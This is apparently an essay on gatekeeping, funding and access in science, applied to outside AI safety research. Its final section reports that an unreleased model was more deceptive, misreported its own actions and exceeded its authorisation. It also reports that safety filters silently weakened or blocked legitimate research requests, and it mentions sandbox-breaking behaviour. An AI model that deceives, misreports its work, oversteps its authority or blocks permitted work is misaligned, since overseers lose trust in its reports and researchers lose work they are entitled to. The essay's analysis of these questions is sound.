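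In the draft, each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality would. But committees with close reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published article, excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. The advantage of using insiders is modest, and in the published abstract the benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

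Quality here means citations, which the same community partly controls, since established researchers tend to cite papers that suit them. The comparison also includes only people who applied. The American Economic Association quotes Li on the danger that a "clubby" field discourages students from minorities or rural institutions before they ever enter it. She also told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that a researcher who expects bias may put less effort into the research and the application. A study of committee decisions can't detect these effects, which are close to the deterrence that the star-death study inferred.

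### How much review scores predict

Expert reviewers' scores predicted the results of 137,215 NIH project grants funded from 1980 to 2008. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten points on a 100-point scale, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. These figures are adjusted for applicants' publication records, past grants, degrees and institutions. Without that adjustment, the gap in citations was about 19%, so most of the scores' predictive power did not come from applicants' credentials.

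The comparison covers only funded applications. This avoids confusing a proposal's quality with the benefit of receiving money, but it means there is no direct evidence about the proposals that panels rejected.

An average difference of 15% can be nearly useless for judging a single grant. The average grant in this set led to 291 citations, so 15% is about 44 citations, while the standard deviation was 574. Many grants with poor scores therefore did far better than grants with good ones.

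Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the data in 2016 and drew a much harsher conclusion. In Lab Manager's *Researchers peer review system for awarding NIH grants is flawed*, Casadevall argues that the NIH leaves a lot of very good science unfunded and that its system is worse than a lottery. Fang says, more mildly, that there are limits to how well reviewers can predict productivity from an application. The disagreement is partly about which decisions matter. In 2013 the NIH funded only 14% of applications, so its panels had to choose among many strong proposals, and they may be poor at that even if they are good at rejecting weak work. A lottery among the strong proposals would also save applicants' time and remove bias from the final step, even if the reviewers' scores had some predictive value.

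In an exercise that copied the NIH's procedure, 43 reviewers assessed the same 25 applications and did not agree about their quality, either in their scores or in their written comments. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

This does not contradict the evidence from the funded grants. A final NIH score averages the votes of a whole panel after discussion, which cancels out some of the differences between reviewers. A weak tendency can also show up clearly across 137,215 grants but not across 25. Averaging does not protect an applicant whose result depends on which reviewer they get.

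### Closeness, novelty and famous names

The direction of the bias is less settled than Li's results suggest. In a study of how experts choose among frontier research projects, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues argue that scores depend systematically on the "intellectual distance" between a proposal and the reviewer's expertise. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) describes an experiment with blinded review in which reviewers whose expertise was closer to a proposal scored it more harshly, whereas Li found the opposite at the NIH.

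Several differences could explain this. NIH reviewers know who the applicant is, and their formal criteria include the investigator's qualifications. They may favour people whose work they have cited, while a specialist who reads an anonymous proposal notices flaws that others miss. Li also allowed that reviewers might mark down close competitors. In either case, which specialist reviews a proposal matters a great deal to a newcomer, whose idea may be unfamiliar to every reviewer in the field.

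Names also matter in computer science, where many AI researchers publish. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes the design of an experiment that Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin ran at a 2017 conference on web search and data mining. The organisers assigned 500 papers to 974 reviewers who could not see authors' names and 983 who could. Each paper had two reviewers of each kind, so any difference in its reviews could not come from the paper itself.

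*The present and future of peer review* reports a controlled experiment in which reviewers who saw authors' names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. This is the most direct evidence that an industrial affiliation can help a paper through review, but it comes from one conference, which was not about AI safety. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods, but also cites an observational study that found an advantage for authors from top-ranked institutions at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Controlled experiments are rare, and *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* warns that they can reach incompatible conclusions.

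Conferences can reduce this advantage with little effort by hiding authors' names. This works less well for research on frontier models, because reviewers can tell roughly where a paper's authors work if it reports experiments on an unreleased model or on logs of a company's internal use. Anonymity also doesn't help someone who needs access to a model, because the developer has to know who they are.

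### The case for concentrated leadership

Insiders can help a field in ways other than choosing grants well. Azoulay and colleagues note that gatekeeping may help a young field, because researchers who share assumptions and methods can build on each other's results. The prospect of leading a field may also encourage people to risk starting one. The stars in their sample had made large contributions before their fields became hard for outsiders to enter, and Azoulay and colleagues think the stars' net effect on society was probably positive.

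AI safety is young enough for this argument to apply. If every group used its own definition of "deception" and its own tests, nobody could compare results across models. A few influential teams can settle on common definitions and publish tools that others use. But they can also lead the field to adopt a poor method and keep it too long. The benefits of shared assumptions presumably decline as a field matures.

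Duede and Evans (2021) argue in *The Social Abduction of Science* that discoveries often need both insiders and outsiders. Insiders know what ought to happen, so they recognise when something is odd, while outsiders are more likely to know a pattern from elsewhere that would explain it. Their example of an insider recognising something odd is Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays in 1895. He saw a screen glow near his equipment and knew enough about cathode rays to realise that they could not be the cause, because magnets did not deflect whatever was reaching the screen. Someone without his training would have seen the glow without realising that cathode rays could not explain it. But Röntgen had no theory to explain the new rays either, and named them "X" for an unknown.

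This argument is conceptual, but it fits the results on the deaths of star scientists, where newcomers brought outside literature to a subfield's central questions and wrote highly cited papers. It also depends on insiders and outsiders being able to discuss the same observation. A biologist can publish a strange result in yeast, and anyone with a laboratory can try to repeat it, but a developer's safety team that finds strange behaviour in an internal model may be unable to show it to anyone else.

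### Applying the evidence to AI safety

AI safety resembles the subfields where outsiders were slowest to enter. A few companies lead it, at least by Strauss and colleagues' citation counts. The community is also closely connected, since researchers such as METR's founder move between developers and outside groups. If the pattern from the life sciences holds, some capable researchers in other disciplines will probably see dominant teams and a shared outlook, and work on something else.

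Nobody has tested whether this happens, but outsiders' accounts of their choices suggest a different obstacle. The researchers who told Nur Ahmed that they had abandoned lines of work blamed a lack of computing or engineers, not the leaders of the field. However, people may be reluctant to admit to intimidation, and Ahmed was asking about AI research in general.

The largest difference is that a developer owns what outsiders want to study. Herskowitz was a leading figure in yeast biology, but nobody needed his permission to grow yeast, and newcomers could still study it after he died. An outsider who wants to study an unreleased model needs the developer's consent, however original the idea, and will still need it after the company's most eminent safety researcher leaves. The star-death study found little sign of direct control because almost none of the stars had the formal power to exercise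 it, whereas developers have that power over every unreleased model they hold.

Azoulay and colleagues expect that in fields that depend on expensive, specialised equipment, access rules will favour insiders when a leader departs. The closest case in their data was large clinical trials, which need a substantial organisation to run. The estimated effects in subfields with such trials were similar to those elsewhere, but these subfields made up only a tenth of the sample, too few for precise results. Unlike AI companies, trial organisers also don't own what they study. The economists leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research, and their data could not systematically identify scientists who worked for companies.

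The 8.6% rise in outsiders' papers therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of gatekeeping in AI safety. The life-science stars blocked few people directly, so the figure mostly reflects outsiders' hesitation, the influence of the stars' allies, and the attraction of freed resources. A developer's refusal to grant access would add to these factors. It could have a much larger effect on research that requires an unreleased model, and none on research that can be done with a published one.

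A developer also sells the model being studied, which affects how much weight its expert judgement deserves. In Li's model, the committee should listen to a biased expert as long as B, the expert's private benefit, is not too large. For an NIH reviewer, B is the satisfaction and perhaps the prestige of seeing his own subject funded. When a company judges a proposal to look for dangerous behaviour in a model it is about to release, B may include the revenue from that release. Li found that expertise only slightly outweighed bias among NIH reviewers, who had nothing to sell, so there is no reason to assume that the same holds for a company with a product at stake.

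But the company also knows more than any NIH reviewer. Its staff have the training records, the internal test results and experience running the model, so they can often tell which outside project is likely to find something new. Their advice is therefore worth hearing even though they are more biased. Developers also have commercial reasons to want some flaws found, since a failure that an outsider reports before release costs less than one that customers discover. Their interests probably diverge most from the public's when a flaw would be expensive to fix or would delay a launch.

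No one has measured either side of this trade-off for AI developers. Repeating Li's study for AI access would require a list of all requests, including refused ones, and some way to judge how useful each project would have been. The NIH keeps such records for grants and let economists analyse them, but for AI safety the developers would have to provide the list.

Outsiders could test the role of eminence without company records. When a well-known safety researcher leaves a developer, the company's models and access rules may stay the same. Economists could count non-collaborators' papers on that researcher's topics before and after the departure, and compare the change with that in similar topics whose leading figures stayed. A relative rise would suggest that newcomers had been holding back, as they did in the life sciences. If there were no rise, access might be the barrier, or the researcher,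 now publishing from another institution, might still be deterring newcomers.

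## Public money, private money and open research materials: evidence from other sciences

Economists have asked since the 1950s whether one party's research spending displaces another's. Nearly all of their evidence concerns what companies do when governments spend more. For AI safety, the question is instead how company spending affects research that charities, universities and governments pay for. The evidence is still useful because some of the mechanisms work the same way whoever is spending.

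### Whether public money replaces private money

In 1957 Blank and Stigler tested whether public research money replaces private money by comparing US manufacturing firms that had government research contracts with firms that did not. The answer depended on which firms they included. Across 1,564 firms, those with contracts had fewer scientists working on the company's own research, relative to their size, which suggests that public money had replaced private money. The difference almost disappeared among firms that did at least some research, and it reversed among firms with more than 5,000 employees.

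*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed this study and the decades of work that followed it. In 11 of the 33 sets of results it tabulated, public spending on research and development (R&D) replaced private spending overall.

| Level studied | Results | Found net replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, line of business or firm | 19 | 9 |
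| Industry or country | 14 | 2 |

Studies of whole industries may find that public money replaces less private money because knowledge spreads. If a government pays one firm to develop a new alloy, that firm may cut its own budget while three competitors start projects that build on the result. But two statistical problems would produce the same pattern. When a field becomes promising, governments and companies both put money into it, so their spending rises together even if neither influences the other. Public spending can also raise the price of research, in which case companies spend more without doing more research.

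David and colleagues therefore declined to give a general answer, and instead set out when each effect is likely. A subsidy replaces private money if it pays for a project the firm would have funded anyway. Officials who need visible successes are tempted to choose exactly those projects. A subsidy attracts private money if it pays for laboratories and skills that make the firm's next project cheaper, or signals that the government will buy the product. For the economy as a whole, David and colleagues expect public money to attract private money more often when:

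- the government employs a small part of the research workforce
- the supply of researchers responds readily to higher pay
- the money comes mostly as grants, which carry no promise to buy the result, and less as contracts
- the return on additional private research falls slowly as companies do more of it

Public research can also take years to affect private spending, so early evaluations can miss the effect. One of the reviewed studies, by Toole, found that a 10% larger stock of public basic research led US drug companies to spend about 5% more on their own research, but only after six to eight years.

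More recent studies of subsidies have mostly found that they stimulate private research. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, estimated that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D raises privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm by 5% to 6%, and found that it also raises private research in the same industry in other countries. Because a promising field may attract both public and private money, they isolated the effect of government funding by using predicted changes in defence research, which should depend less on an industry's commercial prospects than other public funding does. Their data cover industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and firms in France.

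The dollar value of these percentages depends on how much governments and companies already spend. If a government spends $100 million in an industry and companies spend $300 million, a 10% increase costs the government $10 million, and a 5% response from the companies is worth $15 million. If the companies spend only $50 million, the same 5% is worth $2.5 million.

### Spending that raises pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, and it takes years to train a scientist. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' wages, most of all in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30% to 50% too high, because they count higher pay as more research. Firms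 that received no government money also had to pay the higher wages, so they could afford less research.

A simple calculation shows how the size of this effect depends on the supply of researchers. Let S be total spending on researchers' pay, w the average salary and N the number of researchers, so that S = w × N. Suppose that a 1% rise in pay increases the number of researchers by ε%. For small changes,

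rise in pay ≈ rise in spending × 1 / (1 + ε)

rise in researchers ≈ rise in spending × ε / (1 + ε)

The next table shows the effect of a 10% rise in total spending at two invented values of ε. The last column is for an employer whose budget has not changed.

| ε | Change in pay | Change in researchers overall | Change in staff at a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +6.6% | +3.2% | −6.2% |
| 2 | +3.2% | +6.6% | −3.1% |

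In both rows, the field as a whole does more research, but the employer with a fixed budget does less. Goolsbee describes the supply of R&D workers as quite inelastic (ε is small), so the first row is closer to his account.

This mechanism does not depend on who is spending, since a developer's salary offer raises the price of a researcher just as a defence contract does. But public money attracts private money in ways that depend much more on who spends it. Governments usually let the results of research they fund circulate, and they can choose projects that companies would neglect. A company chooses projects that serve its own interests and can keep the results secret. Estimates such as Moretti's are therefore weak evidence of how much outside research a developer's spending would attract.

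David and colleagues did not examine in detail how private spending affects public spending, but officials have sometimes cited private funding as a reason to cut public budgets. In 2004 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency cut its budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One reason the government gave was that companies were funding more university research. This explanation is weaker evidence than a measured effect, since officials may have offered it to justify a cut they wanted anyway.

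### What happens when federal grants fall

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023), the study closest to the AI question, opens with the 2004 cut. It examines what university researchers produce when they lose federal money and some of them turn to private funders.

The study used payroll and grant records from 22 US universities for 2001 to 2017, which list every person paid from a research grant and the grant's funder. It linked these people to patents, biomedical publications and confidential tax records of where they later worked.

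Babina and colleagues studied sudden cuts to whole federal programmes, each covering a narrow subject such as cardiovascular disease. Simply comparing researchers who have federal grants with those who have company money would be misleading, because funders choose whom to support. A cut qualified if the programme's funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered, with no change larger than 30% in the two years before. They required a recovery because a lasting decline might mean that the subject had run out of good ideas, while a temporary one more probably reflects budget politics. From interviews and case studies, they learned that agencies often made such cuts to spend more on another programme that year.

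They found 61 programmes with a cut of this kind and 210 that had never had a large one. About 1,300 researchers had received more than half their money from one of the 61 before the cut, and 16,700 had relied in the same way on the 210. The comparison between the two groups takes the form

outcome = β × (after the cut) + lead researcher + department in that year + error

The "lead researcher" term removes lasting differences between research groups, and the "department in that year" term removes anything that affected a whole department at once. β is the effect of the cut after removing these influences. For funding and publications, the economists also removed lasting differences between individuals.

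Programme budgets recovered within three years, but the researchers' own federal funding did not. A laboratory that cannot renew a grant may lose its graduate students to other projects, and they do not return when funding is restored.

| Outcome for an affected researcher | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Federal funding | −28% |
| Total funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that normally receive some | +29% (significant only at the 10% level) |
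| Chance of starting or joining a brand-new high-tech company | about −80% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | roughly doubled |
| Publications | −15% |
| Basic-science publications | −26% |
| Publications that patents later cite | +29% |
| Chance of working at a university | about −30% |

The percentages for start-ups and patents are large partly because both events are rare. In an average year, about 0.23% of the researchers joined a new high-tech company, and 0.23% were inventors on a patent.

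Several checks suggest that the cuts caused these changes. The two groups followed similar trends before the cuts. The effects on funding, start-ups and patents were larger for researchers whose grants were at least two years old, who needed new money sooner. In the same subjects, patents and start-ups did not change in the wider economy, where federal grants matter little. The fall in total publications is the least certain result. It is no longer statistically significant when the economists allow for similarities between researchers in the same department or programme, although the falls in basic, highly cited and high-impact publications remain significant.

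Private money replaced only a little of the federal money the researchers lost. On average, 80% of their funding was federal and 13% private. A researcher with $100,000 in those proportions would lose about $22,000 from a 28% cut in federal money and gain less than $4,000 from a 29% rise in private money. This estimate is rough because the private share differs between fields, but it means that the main change for these researchers was that they had less money.

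### Whether the amount of money or its source mattered

Babina and colleagues consider three explanations and find the most convincing to be that private funders want to own the results. If researchers had become less productive for lack of money, they should have produced fewer patents as well as fewer papers, but they produced more patents. If private funders had pushed them from basic to applied work, start-ups should have become more common, since a start-up needs an applied idea, but start-ups became rarer.

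Contracts support this reading. Under one agreement between New York University's medical school and a company whose name is redacted, the company owns all the results and treats them as confidential, while the university may use them only for internal research and teaching. The University of Maryland's standard contract requires the university to notify a sponsor of results within 60 days, after which the sponsor may negotiate an exclusive licence. University contract officers told the economists that companies usually ask for stricter terms than those in the standard contracts. Federal grants generally come with no such contract. For example, Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed the algorithm behind Google on a federal grant as students at Stanford, and were free to start a company based on it.

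Companies also owned more of the patents after a cut. When a company owned a patent, it had also funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% expected from random matching of funders and owners. But companies owned only about one in eight of the additional patents. Universities or researchers owned the rest, though a sponsor may have had a right to license some of them. The ownership explanation also fits poorly with what happened after 27 temporary increases in federal funding. Researchers published more and patented less, as expected, but they also founded fewer start-ups. Those estimates are imprecise because there were so few increases.

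"Private" money in these records also includes some grants from non-profits, which may not want to own what they fund. The study cannot separate their influence from that of companies. This is an important limitation for AI safety, where foundations fund a large part of the outside work.

It is also unclear whether the cuts sent people to established companies, the kind that usually fund university research. *The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the research by Babina, He and colleagues, reported that a larger federal share of funding made researchers less likely to join an established company. The published article found no consistent effect on jobs at older companies. After the cuts, people became less likely to work at a university and more likely to join new or young companies overall, including small businesses such as coffee shops, but less likely to join high-tech ones. However,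 among people with private funding who later worked for any of about 500 funding companies, 20% went to the one that had paid for their research.

Outsiders in AI safety can learn more from the study about the terms of company money than about its amount. The researchers in the study turned to private funders after losing public money, but an outside group with other stable income could accept a developer's grant without such a loss. If the developer neither owned the results nor had a say over publication, the ownership explanation would give little reason to expect less open research. Under a contract like the medical school's, however, the developer could keep an unwelcome finding confidential. Researchers who study developers' models have little to patent, so control over publication would probably matter more to them than it did to the scientists in this study.

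### Few large grants or many small ones

Funders who want to support outside research also have to decide how many groups to support. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed the arguments and two decades of evidence on this question. They screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favour spreading money more widely, and a substantial number of studies find that output rises in proportion to grant size or more slowly.

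Large grants can pay for expensive equipment and permanent technical staff, and they spare good researchers from constantly applying for money. Smaller grants let a funder back more ideas, which matters because reviewers are poor at ranking strong proposals, as the NIH evidence showed. Large grants tend to go to people with excellent records, who would probably have produced more than average with any grant. If output per dollar falls as grants grow despite this, the extra money probably has less effect than it appears to.

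An invented example shows why the best way to divide research money can depend on the type of research. Suppose a team with g million dollars produces g^0.7 units of useful work, so each additional dollar adds less than the last. One team with $10 million produces about 5 units, while ten teams with $1 million each produce 10 units in total. Now suppose every team must first spend $900,000 on secure equipment and specialist engineers. The single team has $9.1 million left and produces about 4.7 units, while the ten small teams have $100,000 left each and produce about 2 units in total.

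Much of the evidence on grant size comes from fields where a small laboratory can do useful work, which resembles the first case. Research on an unreleased frontier model may resemble the second, since each group needs security measures and people who can run the model well. Even then, the money would not all have to go to one group. If a funder or developer paid for a secure facility shared by ten teams, each team could choose its own questions without paying the full fixed cost itself.

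### Mice, genes and satellite images

The studies of research materials are more directly relevant to access, because in each case someone owned something other scientists needed. Babina and colleagues cite two of these studies, on engineered mice and on gene sequences, as evidence that science helps later research more when it is more open.

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to important kinds of genetically engineered mice. It had an exclusive licence to Harvard's patent on a mouse prone to cancer, and it held the patent on a tool for switching genes off in chosen tissues. It attached conditions that many academics disliked, such as a claim on what they later discovered with the mice. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH reached agreements with DuPont that made these mice cheaper and easier for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016)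 compared research that built on those mice with research on engineered mice the agreements did not cover, before and after the change. Easier access brought in new researchers and widened the range of research topics, and it did not reduce the number of new engineered mice that scientists created.

Like the researchers who entered a subfield after its star died, these newcomers had been kept out, but by a contract rather than a person. This is better evidence that an owner's terms can hold back outsiders than the star deaths are, because the leading scientists stayed and only the terms changed.

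Access to satellite images had similar effects. The US Landsat programme has photographed the Earth's surface since 1972, but for years its images were expensive and users could not freely share them. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, followed about 24,000 publications based on Landsat images as prices fell and the sharing rules loosened. Scientists published more, and their work was of higher quality by the study's measures. Those at lower-ranked institutions and in developing countries gained most, presumably because researchers with generous budgets had been buying the images all along. Newcomers often studied neglected regions close to home.

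### Why the gene studies disagree

Two studies of human genes seem to reach opposite conclusions about ownership. Around 2000 the company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. Celera sequenced some genes first and restricted the use of those sequences by contract until the public project had sequenced them too, which took at most two years. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20% to 30%, compared with genes that had always been public. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended.

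Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had no important average effect on later research or products. They showed that simply comparing patented genes with unpatented ones would be misleading, because the patented genes already looked more valuable before they were patented. So they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used differences in how lenient patent examiners are, which make part of the decision a matter of luck.

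Both findings can be right, because Celera and the patent holders restricted different things. A patent applicant has to disclose the invention, so scientists could generally read a gene's sequence whether or not the application succeeded. The second study therefore measures the effect of a legal claim on information that was already public. Celera's contracts restricted the use of the data themselves. Academics could use the sequences for non-commercial research but could not pass them on, and a company that wanted to develop a diagnostic test had to negotiate a licence. Some patent holders may also have chosen not to enforce their patents against academic researchers. Because the two kinds of ownership differ in several ways, it is uncertain how much each difference explains the gap between the findings.

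The comparison suggests that practical access matters more than formal ownership. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a restrictive licence resembles the gene patent holders, because researchers can examine the model while the developer keeps some legal rights. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers, under terms it can change, is closer to Celera, although Celera let academics see its data and developers of closed models do not let them see the weights.

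Neither gene study measures whether ownership encouraged the original discovery. Williams compared Celera's genes with a world in which the same sequences were public from the start. She did not count the benefit of Celera providing some sequences earlier or pushing the public project to work faster. A full judgement of Celera should include both benefits, and a full judgement of a developer's secrecy should likewise include any help it gives in paying for the model.

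### What carries over to AI models

Like model weights, all of these materials can be copied. Mice breed, and anyone can duplicate an image or a gene sequence. But copies of these particular mice, images and sequences did little harm, so economists could treat additional papers as a nearly pure gain. Someone who obtains the weights of a frontier model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. More researchers would surely study the model if its weights were public, but the value of their papers would have to be weighed against the possible harm from misuse.

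The evidence applies much better to changes that don't give anyone a copy of the model. The NIH agreements mainly changed the cost and conditions of using the mice, and Landsat's new rules changed the price of the images and the right to share them. A developer could similarly charge researchers less for a model it already sells, drop contract terms that forbid certain kinds of testing, or give up a claim over what researchers publish. These steps add little danger where ordinary customers can already use the same model with the same safeguards. Letting researchers use a version without safeguards is riskier, even on the developer's own servers, because someone could steal an account and use that version too.

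Cheaper access to models may also help fewer people than cheaper Landsat images did. A geographer could do useful work with free images and modest equipment. Outsiders who study large models often also need a great deal of computing, and Ahmed and Wahed's results suggest that less prestigious universities are short of it. Free use of a model through the developer's servers meets part of that need, but it doesn't cover the cost of training a model to test a new safety method.

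Developers could object that openness would give them less reason to build new models. The mouse study found no such effect, but many of the people who made new mice were academics who wanted to use them and to publish, whereas an AI company needs to earn back what it spends on training. The objection is a strong one against publishing the weights of the company's best model, because competitors could then run it themselves. It is much weaker against giving a few hundred researchers cheaper access under security rules.

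Celera's restrictions ended because a public project was sequencing the same genes, but no public project is rebuilding the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic. Outsiders can study published models that come close to older closed ones, but by the time these are available, the developer has usually moved on to a stronger model. Scientists had to wait at most two years for Celera's genes, and research on those genes still lagged afterwards. Outsiders who wait for a published equivalent of each frontier model may face a similar delay with every new release.

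## The gap between the models insiders use and those outsiders can get

DuPont's mice and Celera's genes each came with one owner and one set of terms. Outsiders who want to use a frontier model face several restrictions at once, and a researcher who gets past one may be stopped by the next. In *Model access for third-parties*, published on 1 July 2026, Cleo Nardo lists five sources of the model access gap, starting with the one Nardo expects to be most severe:

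- Non-release: the company never sells its best model, or sells it only to selected partners.
- Delay: insiders use a model for weeks or months before customers can.
- Safeguards: the version on sale refuses requests that the internal version would answer.
- Cost and rate limits: outsiders can't afford, or aren't allowed, to run the model as much as insiders do.
- Missing fine-tuning: outsiders can't train the model further for their own tasks.

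The ranking is a forecast. Since July, companies have released strong models with less delay than Nardo feared, but safeguards have hindered more research than predicted in the essay.

### Models that arrive late or never

Anthropic's Mythos models are a class above Opus, its previous top range. The company gave about 150 organisations a preview in April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* reports that these included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. A safety researcher outside those organisations could not check Anthropic's claims about the preview or use it for other work.

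On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra filters, to the public. It kept Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, for existing partners. The public waited about two months longer than the partners for a Mythos-class model, and longer still than Anthropic's staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* recounts how the US government then restricted Fable 5. Anthropic later brought it back with a new filter.

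OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September and promised it to paying subscribers within days, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the successor never reached customers because it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, drawing on Reuters, adds that the model was more deceptive than the previous version and did not always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it also fell short on staying within its authorisation.

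That is a good reason not to sell a model, but it also makes the model unusually interesting to safety researchers. To learn why a new round of training made deception more common, they need the version in which that happened. Studying GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released to subscribers and API customers on 17 November according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), would not answer that question.

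Nardo saw perhaps a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy. One commenter doubted that companies could keep growing without selling better models. So far the commenter looks right, since by late November both companies had put newer models on general sale.

Insiders still have better models than outsiders can get. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the estimate is for an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released days after the estimate, though he thinks the two models are fairly close in ability.

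The gap may eventually exist within the companies as well. Another commenter on Nardo's essay expects a leading developer to restrict its best model to a shrinking group of employees, possibly in secret. Safety staff there, and at companies that have fallen behind, could then have no more access than outsiders.

### What a delay costs

Let U(T) be the speed-up that the best model at time T gives to research. If U is 2, a two-month project takes one month. When outsiders have to use the model that insiders had d months earlier, insiders work faster by a factor of

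U(T) / U(T − d)

Nardo fills in this formula with numbers from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how AI might speed up its own development. The ratios below follow from those numbers. Nardo marks outsiders' speed-ups for June 2028 as guesses.

| Date in the scenario | Insiders | Outsiders, 3 months behind | Ratio | Outsiders, 6 months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8x | 2x | 1.4 | 1.5x | 1.9 |
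| February 2029 | 84x | 9x | 9 | 3.3x | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700x | 84x | 20 | 9x | 189 |

The same three-month delay costs outsiders far more in 2029 than in 2028, but only because the forecast has growth itself accelerating. Under ordinary exponential growth, U(T) = U₀e^(gT), and the ratio is

U(T) / U(T − d) = e^(gd)

which depends on the length of the delay and not on the date. In the scenario, the speed-up multiplies by about 2.7 between August and November 2028 and by about 9 over the next three months. If it had kept multiplying by 2.7 every three months, insiders would have a speed-up of about 25x in February 2029, and a three-month delay would still cost outsiders a factor of 2.7.

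These forecasts come from a single model, and Nardo expects the table to overstate the gap, because it describes software research and outsiders will often work on subjects where AI helps less. For example, suppose AI can speed up only 80% of an outside group's work, and the rest is meetings, interviews and waiting for other people. With the 84x model, a project takes 0.2 + 0.8/84 of its original time, an overall speed-up of 4.8x. With the 9x model, the overall speed-up is 3.5x. The group would then work about 1.4 times as fast with the better model as with the weaker one, rather than about 9 times as fast.

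METR's estimate also gives a rough upper limit on how much delayed access to models slows outsiders today. If insiders work 1.9 times as fast as they would without AI, then outsiders with no AI would be slower by a factor of 1.9, and outsiders with the latest public models must be less far behind. The comparison is loose, because METR measured progress within one company. But it suggests that the delay does not yet slow outsiders' work much, and that Nardo's argument is mainly about the next few years.

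The formula applies only to using a model as a research tool. When researchers study the model itself, delay means that their findings arrive after the company has made its decisions about release.

### Safeguards that block legitimate research

Fable's main filters are classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch.

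An average over all customers is a poor guide to the experience of safety researchers, who often work on the flagged subjects. Nardo wrote that refusals were not yet a problem and that no outside safety researcher seemed to be complaining, but several replied with complaints. One said that cyber safeguards, even on the older Opus 4.8, had recently been a "huge issue" for their group's work on AI control, the study of how to limit the damage an untrusted model can do. A researcher at Forethought, which works on long-term strategy, reported that Fable often blocked requests as harmless as reviewing a document.

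Fable 5 also had a filter for research on AI itself, which was at first hidden from users. The model's system card, the safety document published at launch, said that Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models. It would do this without telling the user, by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the passage in full and explains why safety researchers were alarmed. Much of their work, such as new training methods meant to make models safer, closely resembles frontier development. The essay's author asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the filter, so they hesitated to use the model at all.

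Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations accounted for 0.1% of traffic, the limits would affect about 30% of their requests. If they were ten times as active as the average customer, the share would be about 3%. Either share is enough to spoil an experiment when the researcher can't tell which answers the filter has weakened.

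Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised within about two days of the launch and promised to make the limits visible. The company warned that the change could lead to more false alarms. Soon afterwards, a user checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper had a request diverted to Opus 4.8, which was a nuisance, but the user knew which model had answered.

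The filters have since come to block less often. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Organisations can also apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser filters, through verification programmes for those two fields.

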